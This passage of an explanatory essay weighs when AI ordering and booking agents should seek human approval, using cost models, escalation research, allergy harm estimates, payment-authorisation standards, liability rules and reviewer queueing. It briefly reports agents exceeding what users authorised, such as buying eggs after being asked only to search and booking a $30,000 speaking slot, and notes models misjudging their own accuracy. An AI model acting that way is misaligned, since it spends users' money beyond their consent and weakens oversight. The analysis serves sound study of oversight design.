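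*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers tire as requests accumulate, so a system that sends everything to a person can be less safe than one that sends less. Besides costing $0.25, each false alarm may therefore make the user less careful with the next request.

A designer can avoid some of this by asking for approval only of orders the verifier marks as uncertain. Suppose it marks 10% of dinner orders this way, and these include 80% of the unsafe orders it would otherwise let through. Sending only these to a person who catches 70% of the errors brings the expected cost to $0.49, compared with $0.58 when a person must approve every order. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for a similar policy, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions go to human reviewers. The saving depends on the verifier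 marking the right orders as uncertain, because no person will review the satay if the verifier confidently marks it as safe.

The calculation also treats each error as separate, but one error can lead to others. An agent might wrongly save "no allergies" to the user's profile and rely on it for every later order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect. When errors don't spread, the best policy in its model is to review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. When errors spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even if the harm from a single action is less than the cost of a review. A change to the allergy record may therefore need human approval even when an ordinary order doesn't.

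### Errors that arise in the kitchen

So far, the calculation assumes that someone could detect every unsafe order from the form. If one in five unsafe orders becomes unsafe in the kitchen, no check of the form can remove $2.00 of the original $10.00.

The checks can then reduce only the other $8.00. The verifier alone costs $2.83 per order, and both checks together cost $2.52. Even a free and perfect check would leave $2.00. If ordering from a restaurant that doesn't cook with peanuts removed that risk, it would be worth paying up to $2.00 more per order.

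### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's two thresholds

The idea of accepting a penalty to avoid an uncertain decision comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or reject it and leave it for a person. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best overall system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based version of the reject option, which aims to minimize the expected loss.

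DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. If an agent has a probability *q* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × the loss from an error. Asking a person costs a fixed amount. The agent should therefore ask when:

*q* < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ loss from an error)

If asking costs $0.25 and the person always gives the right answer, the agent should place the pizza order without asking only if it is at least 98.3% sure. The threshold is 99.94% for the flight. For the allergy it is 99.995%, which allows one error in 20,000 orders.

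DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models follow such a rule. They gave eight models decisions from sets of real human data, such as whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, along with a hint about how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. Without any information about costs, the accuracy at which models switched from passing the decision on to acting ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. A value over 100% means the model would tend to ask even if it were certain to be right.

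The researchers then told the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A small Qwen model trained to work out the expected penalties step by step was right almost every time, but its accuracy fell to about 84% without the hint, which an ordering agent wouldn't normally get. When the models judged their own accuracy, they overestimated it in 66% of comparisons.

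The highest ratio in the training data was 50, whereas in the allergy case a $5,000 loss is 20,000 times the cost of a $0.25 question. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by even one percentage point can't tell whether it has reached 99.995%. When the potential harm is severe, the decision to ask should therefore depend on error rates measured in tests and on facts about the order, such as an allergy on file, rather than on the agent's own confidence.

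Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) added a third choice, doing nothing. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. The value of each choice depends on whether the user wants the help, and comparing those values gives two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

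Operator bought eggs when Fowler had asked only for a search, which illustrates why the middle range matters. Even if the agent had thought it 90% likely that he wanted to buy, the 10% chance of an unwanted $31.43 purchase would have had an expected cost of up to $3.14, compared with about $0.25 for asking him.

Horvitz also showed that the thresholds depend on the user's situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts at those times. LookOut users could set the two thresholds directly, without giving a value to each outcome. An ordering service could offer a similar setting, such as "always ask me before buying a non-refundable ticket".

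### When a question is worth asking

A question at the start of an order is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the order enough to justify the trouble. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966).

Suppose the agent has no allergy on file. *Food allergy risks and dining industry* estimates that 10.8% of US adults have a food allergy. If nine in ten of them would already have mentioned it, and one in ten of those who hadn't would react to the chosen dish, the chance of a conflict is about 0.1%. If each conflict does $5,000 of harm, the expected loss is about $5.40, so a $0.25 question is well worth asking. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the user would prefer rice to noodles, and that getting the preferred dish is worth $1. Asking about this is worth at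 most $0.20. The agent is far more likely to be wrong about the noodles, but the allergy question is more valuable because a mistake would do much more harm.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation during a task. The model listed what the user might want and how likely each possibility was, then simulated the answers to several questions. It estimated how much each answer would improve its choice, subtracted a penalty for asking, and asked the best question only if the result was positive. In one test, the model saw a traveller's five previous flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. In another, it had to shop from a vague request such as "buy a t-shirt".

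Across these and two guessing tasks, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold tuned to the task. But the method relies on the model's own assessment of what could go wrong. If the model doesn't connect satay with peanuts, the method will assign little value to asking about them.

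In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also considered whether the user could correct the agent afterward. On household tasks with simulated users, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, asking first often brought no benefit by the method's estimate. Asking before adding a dish to the basket often brings no benefit either, because the user can still swap it, but the user can't correct the choice after someone has eaten the dish.

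Ordinary reasoning models did worse in these tests and asked fewer questions when they spent more effort on reasoning. A service therefore can't assume that giving a model more time to reason will make it ask about allergies.

Asking the user to check an agent's work partway through a long task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the steps that followed. They tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent while it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task when they checked at the recommended points and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred checking at the recommended points.

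Nearly all the benefit came from errors made early in the task. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. Someone booking a trip would therefore gain most from confirming the dates before the agent searches for hotels. A dinner order has too few steps to gain much. The model counts only time, so it doesn't show when a check is worthwhile for safety. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

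### What an allergic reaction costs

The $5,000 loss is an average over unsafe orders with very different outcomes. The user may notice the peanuts and throw the food away, have a mild reaction at home, or need an ambulance for anaphylaxis, a serious allergic reaction that usually starts quickly and can be fatal.

*Food allergy severity across the world* (Arasi, Morais-Almeida et al., 2025) reports a survey of 157 allergy centers in 50 countries. The North American centers' average cost estimates were about $1,255 for an emergency department visit, $1,500 for an ambulance call and $4,240 for a day in intensive care. A reaction that requires an ambulance and an emergency visit therefore costs about $2,755, and a day in intensive care raises that to about $7,000. Across all the centers, 35% of patients with anaphylaxis had severe symptoms that affected their breathing or circulation, although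 specialist centers probably see the worst cases.

European figures are lower. *Consensus on DEfinition of Food Allergy SEverity (DEFASE)* reports an average cost of €1,895 per patient with severe anaphylaxis, or €2,265 at 2020 prices, including indirect costs. Much larger figures often describe the yearly cost of having an allergy rather than the cost of one wrong meal. For example, *Research Advancements in Peanut Proteins* reports average health-care costs of $6,436 for patients with a peanut allergy and $3,493 for comparable people without one.

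Deaths from food anaphylaxis are rare. *Food anaphylaxis in the United Kingdom* identified 152 deaths probably caused by it between 1998 and 2018. Over that period, the share of hospital cases that ended in death fell from 0.70% to 0.19%, or to 0.30% if suspected cases are included. *Global trend of food‐induced anaphylaxis* puts this share at 0.25% to 0.33% for hospital and emergency patients in the United States. The risk is higher for teenagers, young adults and people with uncontrolled asthma.

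To include death in the expected cost, an analyst has to assign it a dollar value. Government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses this value for analyses with a base year of 2025.

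The table combines this value with $2,755 in medical costs and another invented figure, a one-in-eight chance that an unsafe order leads to a reaction that needs hospital care.

| Chance of death per hospital-treated reaction | Cost per reaction | Average loss per unsafe order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $2,900 | $360 |
| 0.19% | $29,700 | $3,700 |
| 0.33% | $49,600 | $6,200 |

The top row uses a much lower figure from *Addressing Common Misconceptions in Food Allergy*, which puts the overall death rate from anaphylaxis below 0.001% of cases. That figure probably includes many reactions that never reach a hospital, so it is likely too low for those that do. Based on the other two rows, $5,000 seems a plausible average, but only if the one-in-eight assumption is roughly right. If half of unsafe orders led to hospital care, the loss in those rows would be about $15,000 to $25,000.

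In the two lower rows, most of the cost comes from the small chance of death. A company that counted only the medical bills would set the loss at about $340 per unsafe order and conclude that approval wasn't worth adding.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

A fair objection to the formula is that its precision is false, because nobody knows how often a particular agent orders peanuts for someone allergic to them. Wrong probabilities also lead to wrong decisions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju similarly prove that the more an agent overestimates or underestimates its accuracy, the higher the expected cost.

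One reply is to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. The table shows how much money human approval saves or loses per dinner order after the verifier has run, with the loss fixed at $5,000.

| Chance of an unsafe order | Person catches 70% of the verifier's misses | Person catches 20% of the verifier's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Loses $0.18 | Loses $0.23 |
| 0.2% | Saves $0.45 | Loses $0.05 |
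| 2% | Saves $6.75 | Saves $1.75 |

The verifier is worth using across this whole range. Even at 0.02%, it prevents $0.90 of expected loss for about $0.03. The case for approval is less certain, but asking when it isn't worthwhile wastes at most $0.23 per order in this table, while failing to ask can cost $6.75. Someone who doesn't know which row applies therefore has good reason to ask.

One user would take far too long to learn from real orders whether approval is worthwhile. If the person catches 70% of the verifier's misses, approval is worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe order is above about 0.07%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, a user would need about 4,200 orders without an unsafe one. At one order a week, that would take 80 years, so deliberate tests are needed instead.

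### Whether rare harm can be priced

Even specialists also find it hard to agree on the dollar value of a death. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had written that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. The dispute matters for food allergies because teenagers have the highest death rate in the UK data.

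A designer can sometimes avoid choosing a price for a death by working out how large the average loss must be for approval to be worth adding. With a 0.2% chance of an unsafe order, and a person who catches 70% of what the verifier missed, that loss is about $1,800. If the average loss is already $5,000, doubling the price of a death doesn't change the decision. But if the person catches only 20%, the loss has to exceed $6,250, so a higher price could make approval worthwhile.

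An average can also leave out things that matter to the user. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5,000, but few people would regard them as equal. Fear of an allergic reaction is also a harm, even when no reaction happens. The centers surveyed by Arasi and colleagues reported that food allergy had a minimal effect on quality of life for only one patient in five. A higher loss figure can allow for these things, although choosing it is again a matter of judgment.

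### When an allergy is a limit and not a price

A deeper objection is that a user who says "I'm allergic to peanuts" is setting a condition for the order, not asking the agent to weigh the allergy against $0.25 of saved time. On this view, an agent that knowingly orders a dish with peanuts has done something wrong even if the calculation favours it.

The usual reply is to add hard constraints, which the agent must follow whatever the expected cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent ask a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget. Even a confident agent must therefore ask before taking an irreversible or over-budget action. The budget rule would have stopped the agent that committed its user to a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos.

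This rule would require approval for every pizza order if taken literally, because orders are hard to undo. A food service could use narrower constraints that cover only recorded allergies and unknown ingredients, as the fail-closed procedure does. It can then use the expected-cost calculation to decide everything else, such as whether to ask about toppings or pay for a second model to check the menu.

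Because some risk remains in almost any kitchen, giving an allergic reaction an infinite cost would make the formula reject almost every restaurant meal. A constraint on what the agent may knowingly submit still lets the user decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

Requiring approval for every dinner is cheap for a single user. At $0.25 an order, it costs someone who orders once a week $13 a year. If that person catches only 20% of the errors the verifier misses, approval still prevents $0.20 of expected loss per order under the original assumptions, so the net cost is about $2.60 a year.

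## Consent, liability and who pays for a wrong order

Asking a user to approve an order for satay noodles gives them a last chance to notice the peanuts and lets them authorise the service to charge their card. An automated check can confirm that the basket matches the request, but it can't authorise the charge unless the user has already given the agent permission to spend their money.

A user's approval can determine who pays for a wrong order even when it fails to catch the mistake. Someone who approves a noodle order without noticing the word "satay" has still authorised the purchase and may have to pay for it.

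### Approving an order and approving a budget

A user can approve a particular purchase, or set conditions and let the agent choose within them. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard for recording what a user has authorised, has a mode for each. In one example, "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", the user sees the final order. In another, the agent is allowed to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and the user might never see which racket it picks.

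Someone who sets a budget hasn't agreed to every purchase within it. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance without asking again. Park Jeong-in (박정인), a South Korean law professor, describes a traveller who wants a fully refundable room for up to 300,000 won. If the agent books a non-refundable room for 250,000 won, it has kept to the budget but broken the refund condition.

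American Express has published a framework, Intent Intelligence, that would let a cardholder set spending caps, expiry dates and preferred merchants. According to etailment's *American Express* (2026), the cardholder could also let an agent buy travel insurance only after it has booked the flights.

Nobody can list every condition that matters. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A user with a peanut allergy could also argue that a dinner they can eat was an implied condition, but the argument would be weaker if they had never told the agent about the allergy.

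### How a payment is tied to an approved flight

In November 2026, the booking-technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two smaller firms, Booked AI and Basis Theory, completed a live flight booking in which the payment depended on a recorded approval. The Paypers describes these steps:

1. Booked AI's agent got a live offer from the airline through Travelport.
2. The customer confirmed the flight and the fare in the conversation.
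3. Mastercard's system linked that approval to the transaction.
4. The agent paid with a token, a substitute for the card number. Basis Theory stored the real number, so the agent never saw it.
5. After the payment was authorised, Travelport and the airline issued the ticket.

Under Mastercard's draft standard, a payment should fail if its details don't match what the customer approved, and any further purchase needs a new approval. If the fare rises after the customer agrees, for example, the higher charge should fail. Approval of a final order also lasts only about 15 minutes, so a traveller who comes back an hour later would have to approve the fare again.

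This is one successful booking described by the companies that took part, so it doesn't show how often the match fails or blocks a valid payment. The match also wouldn't protect a traveller who approved the wrong date, because the ticket would match the approval.

If the user approves two portions of satay noodles for $34 from a particular restaurant, and the agent orders exactly that, the payment also goes through. Checking the order against the approval would stop a switch to another restaurant or a price of $44, but it would not detect the peanuts, because they were in the dish the user approved.

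Even a changed product can be hard to block. In Mastercard's draft, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, while details such as the brand, colour and size only provide context. American Express describes a stricter result for its own framework. In an example reported in Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026), a user asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, the agent sends the order to Adidas, and the system blocks it before payment. Both the merchant and the brand are wrong in that example, so it doesn't show whether the system would also catch the wrong size.

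### Buying while the user is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that also covers purchases made when the user isn't there to approve them. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale.

The agent first tells the user how it has interpreted the purchase request. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and signs an "open mandate", a permission that lists the user's conditions and expires at a set time. When the agent finds suitable tickets, the merchant signs the details of the sale, and the agent signs a "closed mandate" for that sale. The merchant then checks the items against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the amount. Both checks must run in code that gives the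 same result every time, not in a language model.

AP2 applies the same rule to the screen where the user gives permission, which should prevent the agent from changing the terms on their way to the user. In the Travelport booking, by contrast, the customer confirmed the fare in the conversation with the agent. But in AP2 the agent still writes the conditions that the screen displays. If it leaves out the allergy, the user will see and sign a list without it.

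AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two conditions for the contents of an order: which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy, identified by product codes. A condition like "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of acceptable seats. A user who wants dinner every Friday could approve five dishes known to contain no peanuts, and the restaurant's software would reject satay noodles because their code isn't on the list. But it would accept an approved dish whose recipe had changed if the code hadn't.

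Developers can add their own conditions, so one could write a "no peanuts" condition and a rule for testing it. The restaurant would then have to supply allergen data that software can read. If the data are missing and the merchant can't tell whether an order meets the conditions, AP2 already lets the merchant send it back for the user to approve in person.

These schemes record what the user approved. Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, argues in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (2026) that such a record will help everyone settle disputes quickly and fairly. It should help when the agent broke a recorded condition, but it is less useful when the agent met every condition and still bought the wrong thing. Mastercard's draft and AP2 leave the rules for resolving disputes to others. In *Inside agentic commerce* (2026), Mastercard's Reiskind, McWaters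 and Vale ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay, but don't choose one.

### Who pays under US payment rules

In the United States, who pays for a wrong order depends partly on the payment method. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it presumes that a payment was authorised if the consumer gave an agent the means to make it, even if the agent went beyond its instructions.

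Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats a purchase as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. That arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, not the bank. A restaurant that delivered exactly what the agent ordered would have good reason to contest the dispute.

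Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells a way to verify who is behind a purchase, told Kiplinger that banks consider customers responsible for purchases made by agents they authorised. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but his account agrees with the legal analysis.

The law is less clear about disputes between the user and the company that provides the agent. No US statute directly covers them, so a court would look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Card network rules may not help the user either. Visa requires these providers to register, verify the user's instruction and keep records, but a provider that follows those rules can still face a claim that its agent exceeded its authority.

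Banks can also avoid the problem by refusing agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports.

These rules determine only who pays the $34. If the user eats the noodles and needs an ambulance, recovering that cost would probably require a separate claim against the restaurant, the delivery service or the agent's provider, and the outcome would depend on who was at fault.

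### Target's terms and American Express's cover

Target makes customers pay for an agent's mistakes. It updated its terms on March 22, ahead of the launch of a shopping assistant that runs on Google's Gemini. If a customer authorises the agent, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", according to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reports that customers are also responsible for reviewing what the agent does and promptly reporting anything unauthorised.

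A Target spokesperson said customers can still return or exchange these purchases under the normal policy. This makes the terms much less harsh for someone who receives a lamp in the wrong colour, but it does little for someone who has already eaten the food.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express has promised to cover some of the cost of agents' errors. The agent must be registered with the company and must send it the purchase intent that the cardholder approved. The purchase must differ from that intent, and the cardholder must first try to return it where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error.

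Kiplinger describes this protection as already available, but American Express says it will apply "in the future". *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (ABC Money, 2026) reports that the company's framework for recording customers' intent had no live integrations in October 2026.

Whether the cover would apply to the satay noodles depends on what the user approved. If the recorded intent was "dinner for two, under $40, no peanuts", the agent departed from it and the cardholder would have a claim. If it was only "dinner for two, under $40", the noodles match it, even if the allergy was in the user's profile. A claim may also fail if the request was too subjective to verify, such as one for the "best" dish. American Express's terms don't specify whether a medical bill could count as a reasonable charge.

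A person with an allergy therefore has a financial reason, as well as a medical one, to put it in the instruction they approve.

### What a company owes for its system's statements

A Canadian case shows that a company can't always leave the checking to its customers. A man whose grandmother had died asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the discount after his trip, so he bought a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. In 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages.

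The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website. As Park explains, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken enough care over what its chatbot told customers, and that the customer had no duty to check one page against another.

The ruling would be most relevant if a delivery service's own agent told a user that the satay noodles contained no peanuts. The user would have relied on the service's statement, as the traveller relied on Air Canada's. The ruling is less useful to someone whose agent comes from another company, because neither the restaurant nor the delivery service made such a statement. It was also a small-claims decision about wrong information, and the chatbot hadn't bought anything.

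Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's advice on AI travel agents, makes a similar point about US consumer law. A traveller who asks for a refundable beachfront room for four can reasonably expect a confirmed booking to meet all of those requirements. A company can warn that its agent makes mistakes, but the warning is less convincing if the company advertises the agent as hands-free and then expects the traveller to check every detail.

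### Allergen information and human oversight in Europe

Food businesses in the European Union have duties that a customer's approval doesn't remove. Under Regulation 1169/2011, a business that sells food online or by phone must make allergen information available before the customer completes the purchase, and again on delivery. The rule covers 14 allergens, including peanuts, in both restaurant meals and packaged food. The business responsible for the information must also ensure it is accurate. The United Kingdom kept these rules when it left the EU, and its Food Standards Agency tells takeaways to give the information at the same two points.

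If the menu wrongly lists the satay noodles as peanut-free, the food business is still responsible for the mistake, even though the user pressed "place order". The restaurant has a much better defence if the menu correctly lists peanuts and the agent ignores them. The regulation predates shopping agents, so it doesn't settle whether a restaurant has informed a customer when only the customer's software has read the menu. An agent's provider can avoid that uncertainty by showing the allergens on the approval screen. The allergen information that comes with the food also gives the user a last chance to notice the peanuts.

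The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act don't require an ordinary agent that orders dinner or books flights to pause before it pays. Article 14 requires that people can oversee an AI system, including by overriding or stopping it, but only if the system is "high-risk". That category includes certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, but not ordinary food-ordering or travel-booking agents. Such an agent may still have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

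### How liability changes what a company checks

A company has less financial reason to prevent errors it doesn't pay for. Suppose a delivery service already runs the verifier from the cost calculation, and the remaining loss averages $1.00 per dinner for a user with a peanut allergy. The service could also phone restaurants about doubtful dishes. If the calls cost an average of $0.30 per order and reduced that loss by $0.60, they would be worth making.

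A service that bore the whole loss from a wrong order would gain $0.30 per order from the calls. One that only refunded the $34 meal would save less than half a cent per order in refunds, so it would lose almost $0.30. A service would have to bear at least half of the loss to break even on the calls. Its share of the loss matters less when the check is cheap. Even a service that only gave refunds would save about six cents per order by running the verifier, which costs two cents.

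Approval can also distort a company's choices by moving the loss to the user. For the non-refundable flight in the same calculation, errors that get past the verifier cost $0.40 per booking on average. Suppose the agent's provider pays for errors unless the user approved the booking. Adding an approval screen then saves the provider the full $0.40, whether users catch 70% of those errors or none, because users pay for the ones they miss. The provider has no direct financial reason to make the screen clearer, although it may still worry about losing customers.

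Contracts can allow this. Morgan Lewis notes that a provider may resist paying when a traveller approved an accurate confirmation without reviewing it. That seems fair if the screen showed the wrong city in large type, but much less fair for the short satay screen, which was accurate yet left out the allergy and the ingredients.

The companies have reasonable arguments too. A provider can't plan for an allergy it can't know about, and a merchant usually sees the order but not the conversation that led to it. According to the analysis on Mondaq, some customers will dispute purchases they simply regret. Merchants tend to bear those losses, and small ones may be unable to pass them on to the agent's provider. EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction* calls Target's approach wise while customers are still experimenting with agents. Asking users to accept the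 terms of every purchase would reduce disputes but make the agent less useful.

Some companies may still choose to pay for errors. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026), Luke Gebb, who leads innovation at American Express, says that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring more transactions to its network. The company's promise to cover errors probably costs it little for now. Gebb joked that there had been about as many press releases as transactions, and the company told TechCrunch that it hadn't yet seen a rise in disputes involving agents, Infobae reports. It's unclear whether American Express would cover errors as generously if agents placed millions of orders.

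A workable compromise would be to shift the loss to the user only for facts the approval screen showed clearly. Morgan Lewis suggests that travellers confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms before a non-refundable booking. The longer satay screen likewise shows the key facts before a dinner order, so a user who sees it and presses "Order anyway" would bear the loss. If the provider showed only the short screen, it would bear the loss from an allergy it had on file.

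Under this rule, a provider might protect itself by displaying every possible warning. It should therefore also have to show that people notice the warnings, which it can test more easily than its customers can.

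## What changes when the choice is made for thousands of orders

Someone who approves one dinner a week spends a few seconds on it, but a travel company whose agents make 20,000 bookings a month needs staff to approve them. If each approval takes 45 seconds, employees spend 250 hours a month on them. If a verifier checks every booking first and employees review only the 3% it flags, they spend 7.5 hours.

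Employees find few errors in the extra hours. Suppose 200 of the bookings are wrong, and the verifier flags 180 of them along with 420 correct ones. The other 19,400 bookings contain 20 errors. An employee who reviewed all 19,400 and caught 70% of those errors would spend about 17 hours on each one found. At $25 an hour, that costs about $430 per error, slightly more than the $400 lost on the wrong flight in the earlier cost calculation.

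However, 7.5 hours is a best case. Flagged bookings are the doubtful ones, so they may take longer than 45 seconds each to check. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours. A verifier that flagged 12% of correct bookings, as VeriCUA did with phone tasks, would send the employee about 2,550 bookings a month, which would take 32 hours to check at 45 seconds each.

The company could also ask travellers to approve their own bookings. The 250 hours would then be spread across 20,000 people, and no staff queue would form. Travellers know best whether Friday is the right day, but staff are more likely to understand the fare rules, so the company might still want staff to review the flagged bookings.

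### Why waits grow before reviewers are fully busy

Bookings don't arrive evenly. If they did, 20,000 a month would be one every 130 seconds, and a single reviewer who can handle 80 an hour would be busy only 35% of the time. But if bookings arrive at four times that rate for three hours on a Sunday evening, about 111 come in each hour. At the end of the three hours, 93 bookings are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 70 minutes.

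Waits become long even when the reviewer can keep up on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

average wait = *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c*² measures how much review times vary, with 0 meaning that every review takes equally long. The table assumes one reviewer, random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times that average 45 seconds, so *c*² is 1.

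| Reviewer busy | Average wait | Bookings that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 3 minutes | 1.5% |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 12% |
| 95% | 14 minutes | 35% |
| 99% | 74 minutes | 81% |

A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time needs only 19% more bookings to become 95% busy, but the average wait becomes almost five times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Waits also grow when review times vary more. If a few reviews require a long call to an airline and *c*² rises to 5, the wait at 90% triples to about 20 minutes. Waits would be shorter if several reviewers shared a queue, but they would still rise steeply near full capacity.

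Travel prices and availability change constantly, as Travolution's *How limiting AI Agents capabilities could hit your bottom line* notes, so a delayed booking may no longer be possible at the approved price. If an airline holds a fare for 15 minutes and the reviewer is 90% busy, about one booking in eight will still be awaiting approval when the hold expires. The agent must then search again and ask for a new approval, which makes the queue longer. While a hotel booking waits, the last room may go to someone else. While a dinner order waits, the restaurant may close, or the user may give up and order by hand.

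*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the time in which someone can still reverse the action. The company must then add reviewers, change what it sends them, or block the action. A travel company could similarly compare the expected wait with how long an airline holds a fare.

Long queues can also make reviews less careful. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks an item only if its apparent chance of error is above a threshold:

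threshold = cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

A minute of the reviewer's time is more valuable when other items are waiting, so the threshold rises as the queue grows. In one example, it rises from 11% to 33% when risky items become more common. The reviewer then lets more doubtful items through, even though there are more of them to catch.

An agent can also become less reliable, for example when an airline redesigns its booking page. If the verifier then flags 30% of bookings instead of 3%, review time rises from 7.5 hours to 75. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, show that beyond a certain combination of volume and unreliability, no policy in their model can maintain the safety standard without an endless queue. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*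 (2026) describes a system that stays within a fixed review budget by allowing more errors, so that fewer cases go to people. A company that caps its review hours may unintentionally do the same, unless the cap excludes orders such as those involving an allergy.

### What one company did when its review load doubled

These models are theoretical, but an independent field study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found a similar pattern. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Its only role in the study was to share data.

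Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half of changes continued to get an approval with no comment.

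The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. Developers can also undo a bad code change, unlike a traveller who has bought a non-refundable ticket. The study covers one company that was enthusiastic about AI, so its figures won't transfer directly to travel. But they show that a company under pressure can drift into less human review without deciding which items are safe to leave unreviewed.

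Overload can also drive away the best reviewers. The Conversation's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) reports burnout and high turnover among experts who checked AI output in the organisations its authors spoke with. If these experts leave, junior colleagues who trust the AI more may take over and approve its work faster.

One remedy is to set a maximum workload for reviewers in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends a limit for each reviewer and level of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often reviewers reject them. When the load exceeds the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

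### Errors across a trip of 12 forms

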